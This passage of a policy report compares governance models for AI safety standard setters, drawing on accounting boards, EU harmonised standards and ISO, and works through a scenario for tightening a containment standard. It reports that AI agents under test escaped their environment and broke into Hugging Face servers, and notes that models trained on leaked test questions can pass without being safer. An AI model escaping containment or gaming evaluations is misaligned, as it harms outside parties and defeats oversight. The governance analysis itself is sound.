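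After objections, the trustees reduced their own role in August 2013, the Journal of Accountancy reported. They adopted a final policy on 19 November, set out in the Financial Accounting Foundation's *FAF Issues Final Policy on GASB Scope of Authority* (2013). The GASB can go ahead without consulting them on information it considers clearly within its authority, and must leave alone information clearly outside it. For anything in between, it consults a committee of trustees before adding the subject to its agenda. The two bodies judge the information by characteristics from the GASB's own published concepts, and are supposed to discuss a type of information rather than a specific project.

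This is much better than letting trustees judge a project after its opponents have complained about it. It also leaves existing standards alone unless the GASB expands them. But the foundation said both that the trustees' involvement was limited to "advising and counseling" the GASB and that they had the authority to determine what counted as financial accounting and reporting information. If the GASB and the trustees disagreed about five-year projections, the trustees could stop the GASB under the second description but not under the first.

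Trustees who use the second power are deciding content, at least in outline. They can't choose how many years a projection covers, but they can decide that governments needn't publish projections at all. Since the consultation takes place before a project begins, there might never be a draft for the public to defend. The trustees reviewed the policy after three years and left it unchanged, according to the Financial Accounting Foundation's *FAF Trustees Agree to Retain GASB Scope Of Authority Policy Without Modification* (2017).

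An AI charter could avoid the ambiguity by listing subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and letting the standard setter decide borderline cases unless a court or supervising agency overrules it. If trustees make the final decision, they should at least have to make it in public and before they know which developers would benefit.

### How trustees review due process

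Trustees routinely check whether a board followed its published steps when it set a standard. They reorganise boards or redraw their powers less often. At the IFRS Foundation, the trustees' Due Process Oversight Committee carries out the routine checks.

For each project, staff report to the IASB on whom they consulted, what was controversial and whether they think the board complied. The IASB assesses its own compliance, and the trustees' committee then reviews the evidence. The board can't finalise a standard until the committee confirms that it has finished this review. The committee decides by simple majority. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2020), it can't reconsider the board's technical decisions. It also doesn't routinely verify the information the board supplies, although it can ask the trustees' own staff to look into it.

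Anyone can complain about a breach. The foundation publishes the complaint, and the technical staff write a report. The committee then discusses the complaint in public with the IASB's chair or vice-chair present, and the committee's chair replies by letter. A revised handbook took effect in 2026, but the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026) describes the changes as not fundamental.

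Complaints are rare. The IFRS Foundation's *Correspondence with third parties* lists eight sets of correspondence between October 2017 and July 2025, involving six senders and about four disputes. The best-documented disputes produced explanations and small improvements, but did not lead the board to reopen its decision.

*Due Process Complaint* (2017), an anonymous email, accused the IASB of creating a new requirement for how a company should account for renegotiating its own debt, without proper consultation. The board had put its view of the existing standard in the explanatory text of an unrelated amendment. Its Interpretations Committee had earlier made a similar statement, which drew fourteen comment letters. According to the complainant, none supported it.

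In the IFRS Foundation's *Complaint about alleged breach of due process* (2017), the technical staff replied that the board had only confirmed what the standard already required, so the usual steps for changing a standard didn't apply. They acknowledged that companies would have to change their practice, but said this didn't make the standard unclear. They concluded that the board had met the due process requirements, and the trustees' committee agreed.

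The staff may well have been right, but the procedure wasn't very independent. The board's own staff wrote the main report on whether the board had broken the rules. The trustees' committee had confirmed in May 2017 that the board could refuse to issue a formal interpretation, so the committee was judging a process it had already partly approved. The complaint's clearest effect came in the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook Review* (2018), where staff proposed rules for handling anonymous complaints.

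The 2025 dispute was a harder test because a government was complaining. The IASB was writing its standard for rate-regulated companies, such as water and electricity suppliers. In 2022, after its formal consultation, it developed a new concept that affected which assets and liabilities these companies would report. The UK Endorsement Board, which decides whether British companies will use each international standard, objected in *Rate-regulated Activities* (2025) that the IASB should have consulted again.

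The British government then joined in with a letter of 23 July, *Key issue for IFRS Foundation Due Process Oversight Committee* (2025). It warned that British utilities would leave large assets and liabilities out of their accounts and might find it harder to raise money abroad. It asked the trustees to direct the IASB to consult again and to study the economic effects.

All seven members of the trustees' committee met the next day and unanimously found that the IASB had followed its due process. In its reply, the IFRS Foundation's *Due process for the IASB's prospective Regulatory Assets and Regulatory Liabilities Standard* (2025), the committee relied on a rule that the IASB should finish a standard if another consultation is unlikely to reveal new concerns. It noted that IASB staff had met with the Endorsement Board many times about the concept. Under this rule, an objector that repeatedly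 explains its concerns can weaken its own case for another consultation, because the consultation becomes less likely to reveal anything new.

In response to the complaint, the committee asked the IASB to clarify the standard's objective, keep talking to the Endorsement Board and support British companies, perhaps with examples that fitted their circumstances. But the IASB issued the standard in May 2026 without the second formal consultation, and it takes effect on 1 January 2029, according to BDO's *IASB publishes IFRS 20 Regulatory Assets and Regulatory Liabilities* (2026).

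Defenders of trustees can count this as a success. Britain, which hosts the foundation's headquarters, asked the trustees to intervene in a live project, and they refused, whereas in 2008 they had waived consultation under European pressure. But Britain had less leverage than the EU, and both times the trustees let the IASB go ahead without more consultation. The two cases don't show that the trustees would stop a board that was moving too fast.

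Because its role is limited in this way, the committee also can't answer the main British objection, that the accounting would mislead investors. Complaints about substance don't even have to appear on the public list. In 2023 two organisations criticised decisions of the Interpretations Committee in a letter that stayed private. According to Thomson Reuters' *IFRS Interpretations Committee Decisions Came Under Fire from Two Organizations*, the trustees' vice-chair, Teresa Ko, explained that the letter didn't allege a breach of due process. The senders had also asked for privacy.

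The IASB later reviews each new standard to see whether it has had the effects the board intended, normally starting within five years of the standard's effective date. If the board wants to wait longer, it must tell the trustees' committee why. For the utilities standard, this review should begin by January 2034. But the board reviews its own work, and a bad result doesn't automatically lead to a change. An AI standard setter would need a much shorter interval, and someone other than the standard's writers should do the review.

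### When courts treat a private standard as law

Courts can also make someone answer for a private standard, as they have in the European Union. EU product laws often set broad safety requirements and leave the details to private standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asks for a standard and, if satisfied with it, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard is then a "harmonised standard", and a product that meets it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the law.

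*James Elliott* (2016) arose from a dispute over crushed stone that an Irish builder had used under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone made it swell and damage the building, and the builder sued the supplier. The dispute involved an Irish standard based on a harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU court could interpret a standard written by a private organisation.

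The EU Court of Justice said that it could interpret the harmonised standard because such standards are part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission published the reference to it. But the Court also held that an Irish court didn't have to follow the standard's method for establishing whether someone had broken a private contract. The Irish courts held the supplier liable, and the organisation that wrote the standard was not a party to the case.

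If a private standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal because there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

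The standards organisations read the ruling narrowly. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out that the ruling left their copyright in place. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that officials must now publish harmonised standards without waiting for a request, though it acknowledges that the ruling's reach is unclear. Many standards organisations also have money at stake because they sell copies of their standards. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* considers what the ruling means for the future of the European standards system.

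The rulings would matter to AI if the EU gave a private safety standard the status of a harmonised standard. Developers, their competitors and the public could then ask for access to it, and the Court could interpret it. Whether the Court could strike down its technical content is less settled. A standard that developers followed only by contract, like those of the planned Standards Authority, wouldn't become EU law just because the largest companies used it.

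Free access could cause problems for some safety tests. If a standard included the exact questions used to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, publishing it might help attackers and would let developers train their models on the questions. EU law on access to documents has a separate exception for public security, so officials could perhaps withhold such material. It would be better to keep only the test questions secret and publish what a model must achieve and how an auditor decides whether it has passed, so that developers know their obligations.

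The European approach makes responsibility unusually clear in one way, because the Commission decides whether a private standard gets legal effect and must defend that decision in court. This gives it an incentive to check standards carefully, but the checks can delay recognition. Courts are also slow. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know waited more than five years for four existing documents, and a frontier AI standard would probably be long out of date by then.

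### Divided and blurred responsibility

Responsibility can be divided among several bodies and still be clear, as long as outsiders can find out which body has which powers. It becomes blurred when two bodies can each plausibly say that a decision belonged to the other. Adding a layer of governance always divides responsibility, but it blurs it only if it is unclear which layer has which powers.

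| Structure | Who must explain | To whom | Who can order a change | Who bore a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB with trustees | FASB on standards, trustees on organisation | SEC, and Congress in practice | SEC or Congress | Apparently no board member over loan losses |
| GASB with trustees | GASB on standards, trustees on scope | The public, through consultation | No national agency, though a state can decline to follow | GASB, which lost sole control of its scope |
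| IASB with trustees and Monitoring Board | IASB on standards, trustees on process | Trustees' committee, on process only | Nobody for all users, though each jurisdiction can change or reject its own version | Apparently no board member over loan losses |
| PCAOB under the SEC | PCAOB | SEC | SEC | Board members whom the SEC replaced |
| EU harmonised standards | Commission on legal recognition | Court of Justice | Commission, which can withdraw recognition | Commission, which lost in court over access |

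In the US loan-loss case, responsibility was divided between the FASB, which wrote the standard, and the SEC, which could override it, so critics knew whom to ask about each decision. Under the GASB's scope policy, responsibility is unclear where the trustees both advise and decide. The international audit system is more likely to blur responsibility, since each of its bodies can blame another.

The British utilities dispute shows a different problem. Responsibility was clearly divided, with the IASB answering for the accounting, the trustees for the process and the Endorsement Board for British adoption. But no body above the IASB could judge whether its technical answer was good enough, so clarifying the trustees' role further wouldn't have helped.

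The PCAOB has the shortest chain of command in the table and the clearest consequences, but the SEC did not cite the failure of a particular standard when it replaced members. A body that can easily dismiss people can do so because of bad work or because of their ties to a previous administration, and outsiders may struggle to tell which.

A charter for an AI standard setter could deal with the loan-loss problem by setting a deadline for using the power to order a change. If an independent review found that a model had met the standard and still caused serious harm, the supervising agency might have 90 days either to order a revision or to publish its reasons for leaving the standard unchanged. If there were no supervising agency, the charter would have to give this duty to someone else, and trustees who aren't allowed to decide what a standard says couldn't take it on.

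## Whether the lessons of accounting carry over to AI

Accounting boards write rules for thousands of companies, publish most of the evidence they rely on, and can spend years on a difficult standard. A frontier AI standard setter would deal with a handful of companies, keep some of its evidence secret, and sometimes have only weeks to act. Some of these differences make trustees' protection more valuable, and others make it harder to provide.

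### Few developers and few independent experts

The FASB's standards apply to about 15,000 listed companies, whereas Khan counts about five frontier developers. Five companies can organise pressure more easily than thousands, and each would supply a larger share of any industry funding, so trustees would have more industry influence to protect the board from.

Appointments are also a more effective way to help a particular company in AI than in accounting, because there are so few developers. The questions before the board would change, but each vote would affect the same five companies. Knowing whether a candidate generally trusts one of them could therefore tell a trustee a lot about how that candidate would vote. Trustees from hospitals, insurers or electricity companies would have less stake in the rivalry between developers, although many of these organisations would be developers' customers.

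Independent experts are also scarce, and standards work is hard for them to join. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

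Trustees don't have to be AI engineers, so a trustee layer would use little technical talent. The standard setter would have more trouble finding technical staff, many of whom would come from developers or hope to work for them later. Trustees could check these people for conflicts of interest, as they could check the governors of a self-regulatory organization. But trustees who can't follow the technical arguments would need advice on whether a board candidate is competent, and the best-informed advisers would often be developers' employees.

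### Secret evidence and harm to outsiders

The IFRS Foundation's trustees review due process in public, so critics can point out what the board's staff omitted. An AI standard setter couldn't always work this way, because a government might need to classify some of its findings, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in their Council on Foreign Relations piece.

Without security clearance, trustees could confirm that the board had voted, but not that the evidence supported its decision. Clearance would let them see the evidence, but in the United States the executive branch grants clearances, so an administration could sideline a troublesome trustee by withdrawing one. Secrecy is therefore a fairly clear argument against relying on trustees. As a partial remedy in auditing, Manheim and colleagues suggest publishing auditors' confidentiality agreements so that readers know what the auditors may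 not reveal. A standard setter could publish its own secrecy rules for the same reason.

Accounting also has investors, who lose money when accounts mislead them and so have a reason to ask for strict standards. An AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that makes machine learning tools.

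Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that let products work together from standards that limit harm to others. Companies had good commercial reasons to agree on internet standards, because their networks couldn't have connected without them, but they have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety standards. In some industries a few large customers force their suppliers to get certified, but Roberts and Ziosi think AI's customers are too dispersed to apply as much pressure.

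Trustees can shield a board from pressure, but they can't replace the investors who push for strict standards in accounting. If developers send detailed objections to every draft and potential victims send none, even a well-protected board will mostly hear one side. Paying civil society groups to take part would probably help more than adding trustees. Investors give accounting only a limited advantage, though, since they couldn't save the FASB's proposed stock-option standard in 1994.

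### The case for existing standards organisations

AI technology changes much faster than accounting, but trustees don't necessarily slow a board down. The FASB had trustees in 2009 and still changed its fair-value rules three weeks after a congressional hearing. Some of the slowest standard setters work by consensus among national members.

The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint AI committee has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said these organisations have strong reputations, robust procedures and a record of producing useful standards. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and ISO and IEC already have certification processes.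 A new AI board would need years to build the same standing.

CEN and CENELEC have another advantage in Europe, where following their harmonised standards creates a legal presumption of compliance. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in regulated products. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a revised deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

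In May 2026, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the standards weren't ready. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The two private organisations writing the standards therefore helped to delay part of a public law without anyone having to vote for weaker rules.

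The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. It instead pointed developers to its Code of Practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that standards do.

#### Attempts to speed up the European work

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up in autumn 2025. On 30 September their technical board postponed new AI projects that the Commission hadn't requested. In mid-October it allowed a draft that had passed the public enquiry vote to be published without the usual formal vote. It also asked for small drafting groups of already active experts to finish key standards.

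Skipping the formal vote saves time, but it removes the members' last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry. The small groups are also likely to favour whoever could afford to take part from the beginning, and critics already thought companies had too much influence. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found civil society outnumbered and underfunded. Euronews (2025) reports the group's figures for the share of experts on national AI standards bodies who represent corporate interests: 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

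These shares don't prove that companies control the result, because the process relies on consensus and companies have much of the necessary knowledge. The European Commission (2025) replied that rights and consumer groups were taking part much more than they do for other product-safety laws. The Commission also has to assess a standard before giving it legal effect.

Greater participation can delay agreement, however. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions on which members had nearly agreed. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that fast-track procedures at ISO and IEC involve less rigorous scrutiny and so increase the risk of corporate capture. The European measures probably involve the same trade-off.

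Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the public couldn't see the agendas, minutes or membership of the committee writing the EU's AI standards. The Ombudsman's inquiry, announced in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, concerned the Commission's oversight of this work. She considered the issues significant because the EU's top court has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

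### What standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi

Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in large language models as their case study. They interviewed people who use standards and people at competing organisations as well as people who write standards, because the writers have an interest in recommending more standards. The interviewees generally thought international standards could make models somewhat fairer, but described four difficulties.

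Few companies have adopted the existing AI standards. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards organisations, industry groups and government institutes. A company with many standards to choose from can also pick the least demanding, and the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could add another standard.

Fairness also involves value judgements that technical committees aren't used to making. One interviewee cited the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If 50 per cent of male applicants get an interview, at least 40 per cent of female applicants should too. The interviewee said using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

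Participation was uneven even within industry. Some large technology companies placed experts on several national committees, which can affect several countries' votes at ISO. Other companies, including OpenAI, were said to be largely absent. They preferred faster-moving groups and didn't need common standards for their products to work.

The last difficulty was speed, because an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A committee that started work on the day of the Hugging Face attack would finish in January 2028 at the earliest.

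Roberts and Ziosi conclude that organisations such as ISO should concentrate on writing general rules for managing well-established, "trailing-edge" problems. Faster bodies, such as AI safety institutes and the engineering consortium MLCommons, should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. They oppose replacing ISO because companies have little reason to write strict safety standards without outside pressure. They also doubt that making ISO much faster would help, since its slow consensus procedures are one of its strengths.

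The interviews covered only fairness, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that the case is representative. Fairness is probably harder than containment in one respect, since almost everyone agrees that a model under test shouldn't break into another company's servers. The finding about speed seems more likely to carry over.

Dividing the work this way could solve the speed problem, but it would shift power to whoever writes the specifications. A general standard might require developers to contain dangerous models securely, while the specification's writers would decide whether a filtered internet connection was secure enough. Trustees who protected only the general standard would be protecting the less important document.

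### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues also want faster revision, but they would give the job to a permanent AI audit standards board. They think fixed standards would fail even if the people who wrote them understood current models perfectly. Developers may discover new capabilities only after making a model larger. Users can also find new uses for an existing model. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that internal audits of the model hadn't tested. Outside technology changes too, so a model that is of little use to a bioterrorist now might become dangerous when better biological design tools arrive.

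Fixed standards can make developers less careful. If a standard sets a maximum risk score and lowering the score costs money, a developer has a reason to stay just below the maximum. If the test questions become public, they may enter a model's training data, and the model can then pass without being safer. A standing board could change the limit or replace the questions.

The board would write principles with some minimum rules and explain how to apply them as new cases arose. Working groups would deal with particular uses, such as medicine. Auditors would look at a developer's management and training process as well as the finished model, and would report a failure even if the developer fixed it before release.

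Manheim and colleagues want audits mainly to establish facts. A financial audit can succeed by showing that a company is insolvent, and an AI audit could likewise succeed by showing that a model is dangerous. Regulators and lawmakers would then decide what to require, which would leave many value judgements to public officials. But Manheim and colleagues are not consistent about this division, because they also want standard-setting groups to define tests that models must pass, which would be a safety requirement.

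They say much less about who would control the board. They want it to be independent of developers but open to their participation, and they want people harmed by AI to have a voice. They prefer independent boards to direct government regulation because they expect boards to adapt faster, and they worry that the Frontier Model Forum could keep industry in control of the standards. But they don't specify who would appoint and pay the board's members or who could dismiss them, and they accept that a board wouldn't by itself prevent regulatory capture. They therefore make a case for a permanent standard setter, whether or not it has trustees.

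A board of people who build auditing systems and perform audits would have practical knowledge, but it would also resemble the American arrangement before the PCAOB, when the accounting profession wrote its own audit standards. An AI board could take evidence from working auditors without giving them most of the votes.

A permanent board may also be slow to revise its standards. The FASB and the IASB, both permanent, took years to replace their rules on bad loans. Manheim and colleagues' proposal would need a deadline for reviewing each standard and someone able to enforce that deadline.

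### National and international bodies

The attack on Hugging Face involved two companies with offices in the United States, so an American standard could have covered OpenAI's tests, but it wouldn't have covered a Chinese developer whose agents attacked an American company. An international standard could apply to both developers, but only if their governments adopted it.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that national AI safety institutes help to write international AI safety standards. These institutes have technical staff, government backing and contacts with each other. ISO and IEC are less flexible because they wait for members to propose new work and typically revise standards every five years. They also charge for copies. The paper compares three groups of countries using ratings based on judgement rather than measurement.

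| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU and Britain | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response |
| The countries on ISO and IEC's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Methods for understanding how models work |

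No group gets a high rating on every measure. A containment standard is hard to assign to any one group because it needs both quick revision and acceptance by rival countries. The institutes' government backing can also become a weakness. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, then lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An institute that lost access during a diplomatic dispute would have trouble improving a standard for those models.

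The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues for a network of national and regional institutes instead of a central authority. The institutes would share testing methods and use common categories for reporting incidents. This cooperation could start without a treaty, and regional institutes could test models in languages that American and European testers neglect. But the network couldn't order a reluctant member to tighten its rules.

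On 13 October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter calling for a more formal body. Its 463 signatories came from 34 countries, dpa-AFX reported. They made three recommendations:

- Organisations should immediately adopt strong containment for models capable of cyberattacks, and start by keeping them off outside networks altogether, which is called air-gapping.
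- An international body should standardise safer ways to allow those models more access, and record containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Combining the standards with a register of failures makes sense, because the people revising a standard would see where it hadn't worked. But the recommendations don't settle who would appoint the body, pay for it or make developers follow its standards. The body would be easier to set up than a global regulator if governments only had to adopt its standards, but they could then adopt them late or change them.

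Not everyone thinks a new body is necessary. CNA reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter and has mainly blamed engineering failures for the recent incidents. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that their letter attributes some incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If ordinary security practice would have prevented an incident, enforcing existing rules may be more urgent than writing new ones.

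Four days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may give officials enough power, but that month the Commission still had not requested the detailed standards for general-purpose models.

### Tightening a containment standard in two weeks

Suppose agents in a developer's test break into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An existing containment standard lets developers test cyber-capable models with a filtered internet connection. Investigators find that the filter failed, and experts want to require air-gapping until developers can prove that another method is safe. The change must take effect within 14 days.

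The timetable below relies on several assumptions, since most of these bodies don't exist:

- The investigators know the cause on the first day.
- The board with trustees uses the IFRS Foundation's voting rules, can shorten public consultation to five days, and has contracts that require developers to follow its standards.
- The government agency can issue an emergency rule first and consult the public afterwards.
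- The SRO follows Thomas's design, with 12 independent and ten industry governors. Its supervising agency can demand a new rule within a week, without consulting the public on the demand.

With trustees, the board publishes a draft on day 2. On day 3, the trustees vote on the shorter consultation, which 17 of the 22 must approve. The consultation ends on day 8, and the trustees' due process committee finishes its review by day 11. The board can then issue the standard on day 12 if nine of its 14 members agree.

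Six trustees could stop this by refusing the shorter consultation. Four of the seven trustees on the due process committee could delay it by not completing their review, and six board members could vote it down. The board would have to explain why it chose air-gapping, and the trustees would have to explain why they allowed or refused a comment period of only five days. A developer could still break its contract. If the standard needed legal force in the United States, a government agency would also have to approve it.

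An agency could act fastest. If it had the emergency power in ARI's blueprint, a senior official could halt the tests on day 1 for up to 72 hours. The agency's head could sign the new rule on day 3, so it would apply by the time the halt ended on day 4. The president could stop the rule by ordering the agency's head not to sign it, and a court could suspend it after it was signed. The agency's head would have to explain the rule to Congress and defend it in court. But if the president had blocked the rule privately, Congress might have trouble finding out why it wasn't signed.

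The SRO's supervising agency demands a rule on day 1, and the board votes on day 8. The 12 independent governors could approve the rule on their own, but if one of them sided with all ten industry governors, the vote would be tied and the rule would fail. If the governor from the responsible developer had to stand aside, industry would need two independent votes to defeat the rule. The agency could approve the board's rule by day 10 or, if the board failed to act, issue its own by day 12.

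| | Board with trustees | Government agency | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | Day 12 | Day 4 | Day 10, or day 12 if the agency writes the rule |
| Who acts | Board, after the trustees shorten consultation | Head of the agency | Board, then the supervising agency |
| Who can block | Enough trustees or board members | President or a court | Supervising agency, the president through it, or a court |
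| Who must explain | Board on content, trustees on consultation | Head of the agency | Board on its draft, agency on approving or replacing it |

All three could meet the deadline under these assumptions, but the board with trustees would have only two days to spare. A minimum consultation of ten days would make that board miss the deadline, even with everyone's support. It would be much easier to settle the emergency procedure in advance than during an argument about a particular developer.

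The assumption that investigators know the cause immediately is probably the least realistic. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. If the two weeks had started when the attack ended, half of that time would have passed by 20 July. Compulsory incident reporting, which the scientists recommend, could save more time than removing a layer of governance.

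Emergency powers can also weaken a standard. In 2008 the international trustees used theirs to let banks avoid reporting losses. A charter could allow emergency changes only when they tighten a rule, and make them expire after 90 days unless the standard setter repeats the process with full consultation. Officials could still abuse this narrower power, perhaps by stopping one developer's tests just before a launch that threatens its rivals, so they should have to publish their reasons immediately.

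An international board would also need each country to adopt the change. The EU wrote the IASB's 2008 amendment into law in two days, but other governments might take months. Governments could agree beforehand to apply emergency containment rules automatically for 90 days and use that time to decide whether to keep them.
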